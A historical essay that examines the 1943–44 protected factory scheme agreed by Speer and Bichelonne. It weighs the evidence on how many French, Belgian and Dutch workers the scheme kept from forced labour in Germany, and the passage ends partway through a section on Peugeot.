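Of the 45 earlier arrivals, 35 were born in 1920, 1921 or 1922, the years that the STO law first covered, compared with only six of the 14 later arrivals. The number of men born in other years fell only from ten to eight. So nearly all of the drop was among young men whom the state had called up by year of birth, the group with most to gain from a rule that let them move to a protected factory after their call-up.

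Other explanations are possible. Many of these young men were in hiding by the autumn, and the call-up of the class of 1942 had raised the earlier figure. The register also lists no French employer for the 14 who came later. Some may have left unprotected workshops, in which case nobody broke the promise. Those who arrived in the first days probably set out before local officials had heard of the promise. At least seven of the 14 went to the aircraft makers Focke-Wulf and Weser-Flug, so German armaments firms were still receiving some Frenchmen.

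The places the men came from changed too. About three-fifths of those who arrived in Bremen directly from France in the first months of the STO came from Paris and its surroundings. Between early February and early June 1944, 23 men arrived, none from the Paris area and about 14 from three departments in the southwest. Paris had a large engineering industry with German orders, so the change would fit with protection working there and recruiters having to look elsewhere. But with so few men, it could also reflect a single train from Bordeaux.

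## How many workers did the scheme keep out of Germany?

Speer told the Nuremberg tribunal that after he set up the protected factories, the number of workers going from France to Germany fell from between 80,000 and 100,000 a month to 3,000 or 4,000. He also said that 33,000 went in the first half of 1944, when Germany had planned on 500,000. If the scheme caused that whole shortfall, it kept 467,000 people at home in six months.

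According to the Nuremberg Trials Project, Speer took the monthly figures from an official French report, so he probably didn't invent them. But he compared the highest figure with the lowest, and most of the decline came before he and Bichelonne met.

### Departures before and after the agreement

No single count covers the whole period, but several partial counts are fairly consistent. In *La Résistance face au Service du Travail Obligatoire*, Spina (2019) reports that more than 250,000 workers left between October 1942 and February 1943, and that 165,000 left in the six weeks after the STO law of 16 February 1943. The second figure is nearly 120,000 a month, even more than Speer claimed. This pace did not last. In June 1943 the Free French Press & Information Service (1943), which belonged to de Gaulle's movement, reported 278,000 departures between 1 January and 15 May, or about 62,000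 a month.

By a rough estimate, 9,000 to 21,000 workers a month left for Germany in the four months before the agreement. About 240,000 had gone by the end of 1942, and the Free French figure brings the total to about 518,000 by mid-May 1943. The total by July 1944 was 600,000 to 650,000, so 82,000 to 132,000 left in the last fourteen months. Speer's figures account for about 12,000 of these in the last months of 1943 and 33,000 in early 1944, which leaves 37,000 to 87,000 for the four months between mid-May and the agreement.

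The Free French relied on informants and may have overcounted. But even if their count was 50,000 too high, the summer rate would have been at most about 33,000 a month, well under half the rate Speer gave the court. Berger (2003), in *L'exploitation de la main d'œuvre française dans l'industrie sidérurgique allemande*, also places much of the movement early, finding that nearly half of the deported workers left under the law of September 1942, before the STO existed.

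| Period | Departures | Monthly rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1942 to February 1943 | More than 250,000 | About 50,000 | Spina |
| Six weeks from mid-February 1943 | 165,000 | Nearly 120,000 | Spina |
| 1 January to 15 May 1943 (overlaps with both rows above) | 278,000 | About 62,000 | Free French Press & Information Service |
| Mid-May to 20 September 1943 | 37,000 to 87,000 | 9,000 to 21,000 | Remainder, calculated above |
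| Late September to December 1943 | About 12,000 | 3,000 to 4,000 | Speer's monthly rate |
| January and February 1944 | 4,500 | About 2,250 | Sauckel, in March 1944 |
| March to June 1944 | About 28,500 | About 7,000 | Speer's half-year total less Sauckel's 4,500 |

Departures seem to have risen again in the spring of 1944, so Speer was exaggerating when he also told the court that recruitment had stopped completely. The sample of French workers in Bremen shows the same small rise, from 14 arrivals in the four and a half months after the agreement to 23 in the next four. Only five arrived after 9 June, when the Allies had already landed in Normandy, so very few workers probably went to Germany in July and August.

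The French prosecutor Herzog gave a larger total of 738,000 French workers "pressed into compulsory labor service", in the words of the Robert H. Jackson Center. This total may include people who worked in France, since the phrase doesn't specify Germany and Vichy's labor laws also applied to work in France. Counts of how far France met each labor levy can also overstate how many workers left the country. A French report in the trial record of the Nuremberg Trials Project (1946) treats the conversion of prisoners of war into civilian workers as part of the second levy. Those men were already in Germany, so Sauckel could fill part of a quota without taking more workers from France.

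### Hitler's orders of January 1944

Sauckel and Speer took their quarrel to Hitler at the start of 1944, when departures were down to a few thousand a month. Hans Lammers, the head of Hitler's chancellery, kept minutes of the main conference on 4 January, which survive as the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Allocation of Labor 1944* (1944). Sauckel said he needed to find at least 2.5 million new workers that year just to keep the German workforce at its present size. Speer wanted another 1.3 million, and Hitler wanted 250,000 for air raid protection.

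Hitler ordered Sauckel to bring at least four million workers from the occupied territories, but none from armaments plants or their auxiliary industries already working there. Sauckel promised to try "with fanatical determination" but, for the first time, refused to guarantee the number. He said success depended on German police, because local police would not do the job. Himmler, who controlled the German police, replied that he had very few men to spare.

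Speer's own note of the talks, the Mazal Library's *Extract from Fuehrer Conference of 1-4 January 1944* (1944), records that Hitler suggested naming certain French plants as protected, so that the threat of being sent to Germany would push workers into them. Speer told him that such plants already existed, although in his memoir Speer describes getting Hitler's approval for them the previous September. Hitler may have forgotten, or Speer may have told him less in September than he later remembered. Hitler now called the protected plants important and wanted the French to be able to rely on them for the long term. In the same conversation, he also insisted that Germany could not do without more French workers.

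The order also protected less than Speer had promised Bichelonne. A plant making aircraft parts clearly came under "armaments and auxiliary industries", but a factory making shoes for German civilians might not. Shoes and clothing were central to the September program, so Sauckel could argue that he was free to recruit in many factories that Speer regarded as protected.

### The targets for France

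Lammers recorded no separate figure for France. WW2DB's *4 Jan 1944*, an online chronology of the war, gives a figure of one million French workers between 1 February and 31 December. It is a weak source, but its figure averages about 91,000 workers a month, or 455,000 by the end of June, which is close to the 500,000 that Speer gave in his testimony for the first half of the year. The two figures probably describe the same plan.

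This 500,000 is easy to confuse with the 500,000 that Sauckel had demanded in August 1943. *German Demands from France* (1943), a report in New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle, gave the deadline for the August demand as the end of October, two months before the end-of-year date Sauckel had given Hitler.

The figure of one million is also confusing because Speer and Sauckel both used it for other things. In January, Speer hoped to employ a million extra workers inside France. In March, Sauckel claimed that France could supply a million workers for the factories taking over German production and another million for Germany. He based this on an inquiry he had ordered the previous summer, which found that four-fifths of French factories were small and worked only 36 to 40 hours a week. By this argument, France had enough workers for both programs, and the protected factories were the only obstacle.

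### Sauckel before the Central Planning Board

Sauckel made this claim on 1 March 1944, at a meeting of the Central Planning Board that Speer did not attend. Field Marshal Erhard Milch of the air force chaired the meeting. The speech appears in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 2* (1947), the record of Milch's trial.

Sauckel had already complained that French prefectures considered recruitment finished. He now said that they had general orders not to meet his demands, because they could see the German authorities arguing over whether he was a fool. To the French, he said, the term "protected factory" meant only "that the factory is protected against Sauckel", and he could hardly blame them. He had also heard that many protected factories were nearly full and still taking in workers, while officials kept adding categories of plant.

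Sauckel wanted to "comb out" the protected factories. His staff would inspect each plant with the armaments officials and take the workers it could spare for Germany. This would have ended the scheme as French workers understood it, since a man would have been safe only until an inspection found that he could be spared. Speer's official refused, citing Germany's promise. If Sauckel's men did get into some protected factories that spring, they can't have taken many people, since only about 7,000 workers a month were leaving all of France.

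Sauckel had also hired French men and women to find recruits and get them drunk, which he compared to shanghaiing sailors. With help from the SS, he was training and arming a local recruiting force, but he still needed weapons for it from Speer's ministry. Several dozen of his labor officials had been shot dead in the past year. After five or six hours of discussion, Laval had agreed to threaten officials who sabotaged the labor supply with the death penalty. If the French did not act on this, Sauckel wanted the Germans to put a prefect or a mayor "against the wall" as an example.

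This had produced little by March. In two months, 4,500 workers had come from France, while Sauckel's organization had obtained 112,000 from the East. Sauckel told the board that there were still plenty of men in France and that only the means of reaching them had been smashed.

### Did the protected factories cause the fall?

Sauckel blamed the protected factories for his failure to deport enough workers, and Speer later took credit for keeping those workers out of Germany. Although the two were rivals, their agreement is weak evidence because both had a reason to exaggerate. Sauckel had missed his targets and was about to miss a far larger one, so it suited him to blame a colleague's policy. Speer was on trial for his part in deporting workers. Even he conceded in court that the growth of the resistance had contributed to the decline in deportations.

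The timing is also evidence against crediting the scheme with most of the fall in departures. On the estimates above, departures had fallen from nearly 120,000 a month after the STO law to between 9,000 and 21,000 a month in the summer of 1943. The Bremen sample, which is independent of those estimates, shows much the same pattern. About 45 men a month arrived in the two months after the STO law, nine a month from late April to the agreement, and three a month afterwards. Most of the fall therefore came before the agreement, but both sets of figures then dropped again by roughly two-thirds, at about the time the agreement would be expected to take effect.

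Men going into hiding accounted for much of the earlier fall. Spina explains that few hid in the first winter because a man who did so lost his rations and left his family without an income, and the authorities might take an older workmate with children in his place. The Resistance also had nowhere to put him. During 1943 it built networks that placed men on farms, with help from mayors, priests and schoolteachers, and supplied them with false papers. Spina puts the number of réfractaires at nearly 250,000, somewhat above the usual estimate of nearly 200,000. About three-quarters of them hid on farms and a tenth at home, while 40,000 to 50,000 joined the maquis, the armed bands in the countryside.

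Milch gave much the same explanation at the meeting in March. He said that the men ran away as soon as Sauckel arrived, and that no special recruiting force would achieve much while they could. He wanted the army's training units, which were stationed in towns all over France, to catch them. He barely discussed the protected factories. Milch was defending Sauckel against the charge of having created the partisans, and he worked closely with Speer, so he had reasons to look for a cause that embarrassed neither man. But his account fits the dates better than Sauckel's or Speer's.

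French officials were also becoming less cooperative before September. The Wanganui Chronicle carried a report from a correspondent of *The Times* on the French frontier that every member of Laval's cabinet had signed a memorandum in August calling Sauckel's demand for 500,000 workers "materially and psychologically unexecutable". Speer and Bichelonne did not talk until several weeks later. The agreement probably encouraged this attitude among the prefects, but it is hard to say how much of the later obstruction would have happened anyway.

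The Resistance meanwhile made recruiting more dangerous. On 28 September 1943, days after Sauckel's staff learned of the agreement, a group of immigrant Communist fighters in Paris killed Julius Ritter, the SS colonel who ran the STO program in France for Sauckel. Spina says the attackers did not know who he was. Ritter's death may have disrupted recruitment that autumn, but any such effect would be very hard to separate from that of the agreement.

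Transport problems and the Allied landing came too late to explain the decline in departures. The landing was in June 1944, nine months after the agreement, and departures seem to have increased during the spring, when Allied bombers were attacking French railways heavily. Both probably helped to end the departures in the summer.

### What regions and age groups add

If protection caused most of the later fall, the fall should have been steepest in areas with many factories filling German orders, such as the Paris region. The Bremen sample does not fit this very well. It includes 58 men from Paris and the surrounding area who arrived in the two months after the STO law, 12 who arrived in the five months before the agreement, and seven who arrived in the four and a half months after it. Arrivals from the rest of France fell much more sharply between the last two periods, from 33 to seven.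 These numbers are small, and one trainload could change them. But the Paris figures clearly began to collapse in the spring, well before any worker there could have relied on Speer's promise.

A survey of the Alpes-Maritimes, the department around Nice, fits Speer's account better. In *Enquête nationale sur la main d'œuvre mise au service de l'Allemagne*, Panicacci (1974) compared the number of workers demanded from the department between June 1942 and July 1944 with the number supplied. The department supplied 82 percent of the workers demanded for Germany, 55 percent of those demanded for the Organisation Todt, and 112 percent of those demanded for protected firms (18,506 people against a demand for 16,480). No other quota was filled completely. People seem to have preferred the protected firms when they had a choice, much as Speer intended.

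Still, the 18,506 included workers whom the authorities had kept in their existing jobs, and the count is not broken down by date within the two years. The department also sent 11,591 people to Germany, two-thirds of them volunteers, an unusually high share. A person who took a protected job there would not necessarily have been sent to Germany otherwise.

Comparing age groups doesn't isolate the scheme's effect either, because the later drop in Bremen was mainly among the young men first liable under the STO law, who were also the most likely to hide. Without protected jobs, many of them could have gone to a farm or used one of the other legal ways out of the draft that Spina describes in his doctoral thesis, *France and its population confronted to the compulsory labor draft (1942-1945)*.

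### A rough estimate

The protected factories very probably employed hundreds of thousands of people, but the scheme can't be credited with keeping all of them out of Germany. Some would have hidden if their factory had lost its protected status. Recruiters would not have taken others because they were too old or too useful where they were.

One more realistic estimate assumes that, without the agreement, departures would have continued at the summer 1943 rate of 9,000 to 21,000 people a month. At that rate, between 84,000 and 195,000 people would have gone to Germany between late September 1943 and the end of June 1944. About 45,000 actually went, a difference of roughly 40,000 to 150,000.

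The true figure could lie below this range, because departures were already falling and more men would have found farms to hide on as the months passed. It could also lie above the range, because Sauckel had just demanded another 500,000 workers when Speer intervened. Without the protected factories, he could have sent his recruiters into the largest workplaces in France, where the men were easy to find and the employer had a list of their names. It seems most plausible that the scheme kept some tens of thousands of workers out of Germany, possibly somewhat more than 100,000. It is very unlikely that it kept out anything like the 467,000 implied by Speer's testimony.

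### Who was still exposed

Sauckel's 1943 inquiry suggests that he would next look for workers in small and medium-sized firms working short hours. These firms had workers to spare by German standards, and many had no German customer to intervene for them. When such a firm closed, its workers had to find jobs in a protected factory before the labor office could conscript them. From 1 February 1944, Vichy extended the STO beyond the young men it had first called up.

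The 23 men in the Bremen sample who arrived between early February and early June 1944 were older than those who came the previous summer, with an average age of 28 instead of 23. About half were married, compared with a quarter before. A married man in his thirties with children could not easily hide on a farm, and the recruiters may have been taking those least able to escape. In the Alpes-Maritimes, 542 of those sent to Germany had been caught in round-ups. Almost a quarter of all those sent from the department were foreigners, though Panicacci notes that foreigners made up about the same share of its workforce.

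The authorities could still send men outside the protected factories to do building work for the Germans in France, such as on the Atlantic Wall, and Speer's promise did not cover them. Sauckel told the Central Planning Board that he had agreed labor programs with the French government for the Organisation Todt as well as for factories, and that none of these programs had been voluntary (Mazal Library). The Organisation Todt used French, Spanish, Russian, colonial and Jewish forced laborers in about a hundred camps. Its harshest camps were on the Channel Islands, where 800 laborers died.

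Protected status did not stop the police from arresting a worker as a Jew or as a member of the Resistance, because Speer's promise limited the labor authorities, not the police. Deportation by the police and deportation for labor were easy to confuse even at the time. According to Spina, the Resistance took the mass arrests of Jews in the summer of 1942 for a rehearsal of round-ups of French workers. For a Jewish machinist, a job in a protected factory might remove the risk of the STO but leave him at a known address, under his own name, with an employer who kept records. A resister in the same workshop had a further reason to worry in 1944, because Speer, in his note of the January talks, told one of his officials to prepare a request for German police powers to protect the French factories against "terror bands".

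## How did protection work in Belgium and the Netherlands?

Belgium and the Netherlands soon followed France in setting up protected factories, according to Speer's testimony in the records of the Nuremberg Trials Project. So did Italy and what he called Czechoslovakia, presumably the German-ruled Protectorate of Bohemia and Moravia. He said the scheme covered all production in these countries, on the same terms as in France, but he did not mention negotiating it with anyone there. The Belgian and Dutch cabinets had fled in 1940 and were in London, so factory owners in the two countries had no minister like Bichelonne to bargain for them and had to deal with the German offices themselves.

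### Belgium under military government

General Alexander von Falkenhausen governed Belgium and the French departments of Nord and Pas-de-Calais from Brussels, and Eggert Reeder ran his administrative staff. Belgium had 8.39 million inhabitants, and the two departments had another 3.2 million. Factories in these departments did not come under the German general in Paris who helped Speer choose the French protected factories. The Brussels administration and the armaments officers who worked alongside it presumably chose the protected factories there.

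The Germans in Brussels, like those in Paris, relied on local officials. Gillingham (1974), in *The Baron de Launoit*, a study of Belgian industry under the occupation, says the military government never had more than a thousand officials. Senior Belgian civil servants, known as secretaries-general, ran the ministries. Business leaders around Alexandre Galopin, head of the Société Générale bank, had adopted a policy of producing for Germany within limits to feed and employ the population and avert deportations.

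Belgians had reason to fear deportation. Between October 1916 and February 1917, Germany had taken about 60,000 men from occupied Belgium to work in Germany, where some 1,300 died. Germany stopped because the deportations were inefficient and had caused an international outcry. Harvey (2017), who compares German labor recruitment in Belgium and Poland in *Die Arbeitsverwaltung und die Arbeitskräfterekrutierung in den besetzten Gebieten*, finds that in 1940 the Germans assured Belgian officials that there would be no such deportations this time, which was meant as the basis for Belgian cooperation. This promise was somewhat like the one Speer later gave Bichelonne, except that it covered everyone, not just workers in particular factories.

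Germany could keep this promise while it had enough volunteers. About 500,000 Belgians, 27 percent of the workforce, were unemployed in July 1940. By September 1941 the labor offices in Germany counted 121,501 Belgian workers, more than from any other occupied country in the West. The Brussels administration claimed 206,692, but that figure included foreigners who had been living in Belgium and may have included some people twice. Not all of these workers went willingly, since the Germans pressed town councils to cut off relief to people they considered antisocial. Those who did volunteer had signed up for a limited term, but in 1942 the German labor offices began to stop them from going home.

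On 6 March 1942 the military administration made Belgians liable for compulsory work inside Belgium. The secretary-general for labor, Charles Verwilghen, resigned two weeks later. Many Belgians saw the order as a first step toward deportation, and on 6 October a second order did make men aged 18 to 50 and unmarried women aged 21 to 35 liable for work in Germany. Vichy had chosen the same age groups a month earlier, but in Belgium the Germans issued the order in their own name.

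Railway workers went on strike, the king wrote a letter of protest, and priests preached against the military government. The drafting of women caused particular anger. The Germans stopped conscripting women in January 1943, but those already in Germany had to stay.

The secretaries-general had won an earlier concession at the expense of people with even less protection. When the Germans introduced forced labor for Jews in the spring of 1942, the secretaries-general objected to sending any Belgians across the border. The Germans agreed to take only Jews who were not Belgian nationals, who made up 93 percent of the roughly 50,000 Jews registered in the country. Between June and September they sent 2,252 Jewish men to Organisation Todt camps in northern France. In October they brought more than 1,000 of them back to Belgium to fill transports to Auschwitz.

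### Combing out Belgian firms

Officials looking for conscripts searched the records of Belgian firms for young men whom the employer could replace with women or older workers. They called this "combing out". According to Harvey, some firms resisted by citing their status as protected factories.

Their resistance counts against Speer's claim that the scheme covered all Belgian production. If it had, there would have been no industrial firms left to comb out, and no reason for particular firms to point to their status. Speer gave the tribunal no number of protected factories or workers for either Belgium or the Netherlands. It would be unwise to estimate one by scaling down the 10,000 factories he later recalled for France, because the choice of plants depended on German orders and the judgment of local German offices, which both differed between the countries.

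The Germans widened the Belgian draft at about the same time as they introduced protection. In September 1943, the month of Speer's talks with Bichelonne, the Brussels administration prepared to call up all men born in 1920 and 1921. *Belgium Watching*, a news item in the Papers Past archive, reports a broadcast from London that month in which the exiled prime minister, Hubert Pierlot, spoke of German measures to extend the deportations. A further order in March 1944 covered men born from 1922 to 1924. If the administration applied Speer's rule as he described it, a young Belgian with a call-up order could still avoid the draft by finding a job in a protected factory.

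The German labor ministry recorded 91,862 Belgian recruits between November 1942 and December 1943, or roughly 6,600 a month. This total does not show how many left after protection began. Harrison (2012), in *Belgian labour in Nazi Germany*, estimates that 350,000 to 400,000 Belgian civilians worked in Germany over the whole war. About half went voluntarily, though under some economic pressure. France, with more than four times Belgium's population, sent only about twice as many workers. Because so many Belgians had volunteered in the first two years, protected factories came too late for a large part of the workers Belgium lost.

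### Did production protect Belgian workers earlier?

Belgian business leaders said throughout the occupation that producing for Germany kept workers at home. Gillingham disputes this for the period before late 1943. Belgian negotiators often tried to tie a particular order to a guarantee for the workers who would fill it, but the Germans always replied that they had no authority to agree to this. Different offices handled production and labor, so an official ordering steel could not promise that the steelworkers would be spared.

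Gillingham also argues that if production had protected workers, deportations should have fallen as output for Germany rose. Instead, both rose until the end of 1943. Belgian deliveries on German account were worth about 1.07 billion Reichsmarks in 1941, 1.25 billion in 1942 and 1.26 billion in 1943. (The article prints figures a thousand times larger, but its total for the whole occupation shows that this is a slip.)

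His point about authority is the stronger of the two. Deliveries and deportations could have risen together because Germany wanted more of both, and a firm with German orders might still have kept more of its workers than a neighbor without them. But a Belgian manager who accepted an order in early 1943 to save his workers had no binding promise that it would, while the protected factory scheme at least gave managers a rule to cite.

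Sauckel was still in office in January 1944, when Hitler gave him new orders, and Germany was still conscripting workers in Belgium that March. Gillingham therefore goes too far in saying that Speer took over Sauckel's power to make labor policy in late 1943.

By the spring of 1944 the Germans were finding it hard to enforce labour conscription in Belgium. In April Falkenhausen asked for another 500 military policemen, but the high command of the armed forces refused. He warned that one day no conscripts would turn up for the transports. A Belgian worker who could hide might therefore have escaped deportation that spring even if his factory was not protected. In July Hitler replaced the military administration with a civilian one under Josef Grohé, which had little time to change the system before the Allies reached Brussels at the beginning of September.

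### The Netherlands under civilian rule

Hitler put the Netherlands under a civilian commissioner, the Austrian Nazi Arthur Seyss-Inquart. Dutch secretaries-general kept the ministries running under his supervision, much as their colleagues did in Belgium, but the Nazi party and the SS had more influence than under a military government.

*Tewerkgesteld* (Krimp-Schraven 2024), a history of Dutch forced labor, traces how it developed from work relief to roundups. In the early years, an unemployed man who refused a job in Germany could lose his benefits. In March 1942, Seyss-Inquart extended compulsory labor to work in Germany, about half a year before Vichy's first labor law and the Belgian order.

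Klemann (2008), in *Did the German Occupation (1940–1945) Ruin Dutch Industry?*, calculates that industrial production did not fall until after the end of 1941, and that the first year and a half of the occupation was the best in a decade. German orders helped keep Dutch factories busy. So when Sauckel's recruiters began taking skilled men from these factories in 1942, they were often taking them from Germany's own suppliers, as in France.

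### The strikes of April and May 1943

On 29 April 1943 General Friedrich Christiansen, the German military commander in the Netherlands, announced that the Dutch soldiers released after the surrender of 1940 would have to return to captivity. Germany wanted to put them to work. Stroo (2023), in *Duitsland heeft thema dwangarbeid lang verwaarloosd*, puts the number called up at 300,000.

Workers at the Stork machine works in Hengelo walked out the same day. The strike quickly spread through much of the country, and many farmers stopped delivering milk. The Germans set up summary courts and killed more than 150 people. In early May they ordered men aged 18 to 35 to register for labor.

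Only a small fraction of the former soldiers ended up in prison camps. Many hid, and others obtained exemptions. EHRI's *Lijst van bij het rijksbureau in dienst zijnde personen* catalogues a Dutch state bureau's list of its own employees who might qualify for exemption from captivity. The bureau sent the list to the German armaments inspectorate on 11 May, twelve days after the announcement. The inspectorate, which dealt with war production, therefore seems to have had a say in which men stayed out of the camps, and public offices as well as factories were asking it for help.

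### Exemption papers

Dutch firms were asking for exemptions well before the 1943 agreement. EHRI's *Stukken betreffende het behandelen van verzoeken van bedrijven* describes a file of their requests that runs from May 1941 to August 1944. The firms asked the Germans to class employees as indispensable (*unabkömmlich*), which could exempt a man from labor in Germany or from captivity. The employee then needed a document, usually known by its German name, *Ausweis*, to show at checkpoints.

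When Speer's scheme reached the Netherlands, Dutch managers had already been arguing for individual workers for more than two years. Protected status was supposed to replace these arguments with a single decision about the whole plant. The armaments inspectorate was the obvious office to choose the plants, since it knew about the German orders and already received lists of workers. But individual requests continued until at least the following August. Firms outside the scheme would still have needed them, and protected firms might have too, if their workers wanted papers that a policeman would recognize.

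Applying for an exemption was also risky because the employer had to tell the Germans who worked for him. If they refused the request or later withdrew the exemption, they knew where to find the worker. The alternative was to hide. Klemann notes that young men hiding from the labor draft had to work, whereas any activity was too dangerous for Jews in hiding. A metalworker who hid on a farm was therefore lost to his factory but could still support himself.

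### Philips

Philips, the electrical company in Eindhoven, had a stronger position than most firms because the German armed forces wanted its radio valves and equipment. German administrators supervised the company from 1940. Part of its management had left the country before the occupation, but Frits Philips, the founder's son, stayed to run it.

A large employer like Philips could request many exemptions at once, and its German supervisors had their own reasons to support the request, while a village workshop with six employees had no such backing. But the company's usefulness did little to protect its workers once they defied the occupiers. When they joined the strike of 1943, the Germans executed several people in Eindhoven and held Frits Philips hostage for some months.

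Philips also ran a workshop in the concentration camp at Vught, where Jewish prisoners made electrical goods. This work protected them from deportation for a time. In June 1944 the SS sent them to Auschwitz, although the workshop still had work for them. The decision belonged to the SS, which had its own aims and was never bound by the needs of the armaments offices.

The Allies liberated Eindhoven on 18 September 1944, so the company's main workforce escaped the roundups that followed farther north.

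### The roundups of autumn 1944

After the Allied advance stopped at the great rivers, the Germans still held the western and northern Netherlands. They needed men to dig defenses and work in Germany, and the army did not want so many men of fighting age behind its front. It began sealing off whole towns to round them up.

The largest roundup took place in Rotterdam on 10 and 11 November. Soldiers blocked the bridges and roads and handed out a printed order for all men aged 17 to 40 to stand outside their homes with clothing and food for a journey. Men with exemptions also had to come out and bring their papers for inspection. The Germans took about 50,000 men from Rotterdam and neighboring Schiedam. They sent most of them to Germany and put others to work in the east of the Netherlands. The Germans took more than 100,000 Dutchmen in roundups that autumn.

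Before these raids, an *Ausweis* had usually allowed its holder to go to work and return home. In Rotterdam, he could only use it to argue for his release, and a soldier decided whether to let him go. Staying indoors was also risky, because soldiers searched houses and threatened to punish any man they found there. Some men with valid papers may well have been safer in a good hiding place than on the street.

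The papers gave less protection because the army was conducting the raids, and its officers had little interest in promises that armaments officials had made to factories. The factories were also becoming less useful to Germany. By November the western Netherlands was short of coal and electricity, and a Dutch railway strike, which had begun in September, made it hard to deliver anything to Germany. A machine shop that had stood idle for weeks could not warn a German customer that losing workers would delay an order, and its turners were more useful to the army as diggers.

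### How the three countries compare

| | France | Belgium | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| German rule | Military, alongside the Vichy government | Military until July 1944, then civilian | Civilian |
| First compulsory measure covering work in Germany | September 1942 | October 1942 | March 1942 |
| Who sought protection | A government minister, officials and firms | Firms | Firms and public offices |
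| What ended it | Liberation in summer 1944 | Liberation in September 1944 | Liberation in the south, army roundups elsewhere |

Belgian and Dutch officials had no agreement comparable to the French one, which let Bichelonne make protection part of a national production program and which prefects could cite when they did not want to find more workers for Sauckel. Protection in Belgium and the Netherlands seems to have remained more of a private matter between a firm and the German offices. That favored employers with good German contacts, though contacts mattered in France as well.

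It is harder to show that having a government to bargain for them kept more people at home. Belgium had 91,862 people recruited in the fourteen months to December 1943, about 1.1 percent of its population. France lost roughly 1.5 percent of its population to labour recruitment in the two years from June 1942. Allowing for the different periods, the rates were not far apart. Vichy's later success in protecting some French workers also has to be weighed against its earlier help in conscripting workers for Germany.

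In France, Belgium and the Netherlands, many employers were working for Germany before it offered protection to whole factories. Belgian deliveries to Germany rose by about a sixth in 1942 and by less than one percent in 1943. Belgian firms therefore did not need Speer's promise to reach this level of output, but the promise may have given them a reason to maintain it when Germany was clearly losing. Dutch firms began asking for exemptions in May 1941, when Germany was still winning.

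Protection lasted less than a year in France and Belgium before the Allies arrived, so it was never tested for long in places where the factories had stopped but the Germans remained. Only the Dutch experienced this on a large scale, and the exemptions largely failed to protect them. French and Belgian managers who believed in the summer of 1944 that their protected status was secure may have been liberated before they could learn that it was not.

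### Speer's ten percent

By Speer's figures, Germany obtained just under 7 percent of the French workers it had planned to take in the first half of 1944. He told the tribunal that in the other countries, too, it took only about ten percent of the planned number. He gave no separate figures for Belgium or the Netherlands.

The claim is plausible for the first half of the year. Falkenhausen's warning in April suggests that Belgian recruitment was going badly, and Gillingham finds that deportations from Belgium fell after the end of 1943. As a rough check, at the 1943 average rate about 39,000 Belgians would have left in those six months. That would have been ten percent of a target of 390,000, a very large demand on a country of 8.39 million people. So if Speer was right, recruitment had probably fallen well below the 1943 rate.

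Harrison's figures cast some doubt on Speer's. If about half of her 350,000 to 400,000 workers were conscripts, that makes 175,000 to 200,000 conscripts, around twice the number recruited in the fourteen months to December 1943. Speer's figure would be much too low if a large part of these additional conscripts left for Germany in 1944. More likely, most of the gap comes from differences in counting, which had already produced two very different Belgian totals in 1941.

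The claim can't be right for the Netherlands for the whole of 1944. If the 50,000 men taken in the Rotterdam roundup were ten percent of the target, the target would have been half a million. If the 100,000 or more taken that autumn were ten percent, it would have been at least a million, from a population of about nine million. Speer chose the first half of the year, which left out these roundups.

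A low percentage also reflects the size of the target as much as the effect of protection. Sauckel's demands for 1944 were so large that he refused to guarantee them. If he had asked each country for half as many workers and obtained the number he actually did, his success rate would have doubled without any factory losing its protection. Gillingham attributes the fall in Belgium to the general collapse of German authority, which would have reduced departures even if Speer had protected no factories there.

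## How did protected firms behave, and what did Germany get from them?

Speer protected French workers because he wanted more goods from French factories. Only orders that firms took after September 1943 could have resulted from his agreement with Bichelonne, and in the car and aircraft industries most of the important orders came earlier.

Some firms may have had this protection up to three months before the September talks in Berlin. Lessmann, drawing on the historian Robert Frankenstein, dates the first plants classed as *Sperrbetriebe* to June 1943 and describes the September agreement as an extension of an existing system. That is hard to reconcile with Speer's memoir, in which Speer first proposes the idea in July. Armaments officials in France may have been using the label before Speer and Bichelonne made it national policy.

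### German orders before the levies

After the defeat of 1940 the French state stopped buying arms. Car and aircraft makers, which had been fitting out their workshops with new American machine tools, now had little to make. Schneider, the steel and arms maker at Le Creusot, quickly went looking for German orders, as did the aircraft engine makers Gnome et Rhône and Caudron-Renault. They wanted to keep their plants running, earn money for new equipment, and learn from German industry where it was ahead. At this point, two years before Sauckel's levies, Vichy tolerated their search for German orders because it wanted to avoid mass unemployment and feared that the Germans would otherwise carry off the machines.

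Peugeot is the best documented case. It employed 15,500 people at Sochaux and its other works in the Doubs department in 1939, and about 7,500 when production restarted in July 1940. In September it stopped making civilian vehicles, most of which went to customers in Alsace, because the Germans had placed their first orders, for 835 vehicles and 500 ambulances. The next German program, for 6,306 vehicles by the end of March 1941, was so large that the Germans opened their Montbéliard armaments office to oversee it.

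Vehicles alone could not support Peugeot. The vehicles it built between 1940 and 1944 were worth about 1.5 billion francs in total, not much more than its sales in 1939. So from the summer of 1941 it also took orders from German companies for parts, including brakes, shafts and truck cabs. The managers at Sochaux were especially pleased with an army order for half-track tracks, which one internal note called "extremely interesting". The order needed few tools and no specialists, and it would keep 600 to 700 men in steady work. Peugeot also assembled BMW aircraft engines in Bordeaux.

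About 85 percent of the vehicles that France built during the occupation went to Germany. Peugeot's share was probably similar.

### How Peugeot tried to keep its workers

These orders did little to keep Peugeot's men in France. By 1942 the Germans had classed the firm as a preferred plant, and that March the regional armaments inspectorate described its work as decisive for the war. On 5 October several hundred of its workers left for Germany anyway. Most of them (280 men) went to the car maker Adler in Frankfurt, whose employee Paul von Guilleaume had supervised Peugeot for the Germans since 1940. Two Peugeot representatives visited the men in November and reported that they were badly fed and housed, and were doing work they hadn't been trained for.

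By 1944 the Relève and the STO had taken about 1,200 workers from Peugeot's Sochaux plant, roughly one in seven of its 1942 workforce. Those who stayed made up some of the difference by working longer hours. Most had worked less than 40 hours a week in early 1941, but by the end of 1942 they were working 54. Peugeot executives complained to a German army officer that everyone who had sent them orders had promised a great deal but delivered very little, especially workers and supplies.

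In early 1943 Peugeot acquired a much better-connected German sponsor, Volkswagen, which wanted its foundry and presses and was competing for them with the aircraft maker Junkers. Ferdinand Porsche, designer of the Volkswagen car and one of the company's managing directors, had direct access to Hitler. When recruiters were about to take another 400 men from Peugeot, he telegraphed a protest to Sauckel.

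General Max Thoenissen, who ran German procurement in Paris, was unimpressed. He said that if Porsche succeeded, the 400 workers would have to come from other armaments plants, and that Porsche might also get extra food and fuel for Sochaux, creating a "paradise" there. In early March, after a one-day strike, Porsche got the levy stopped and received permission to hire a good many new workers. Some men still left, including Jean Vernier.

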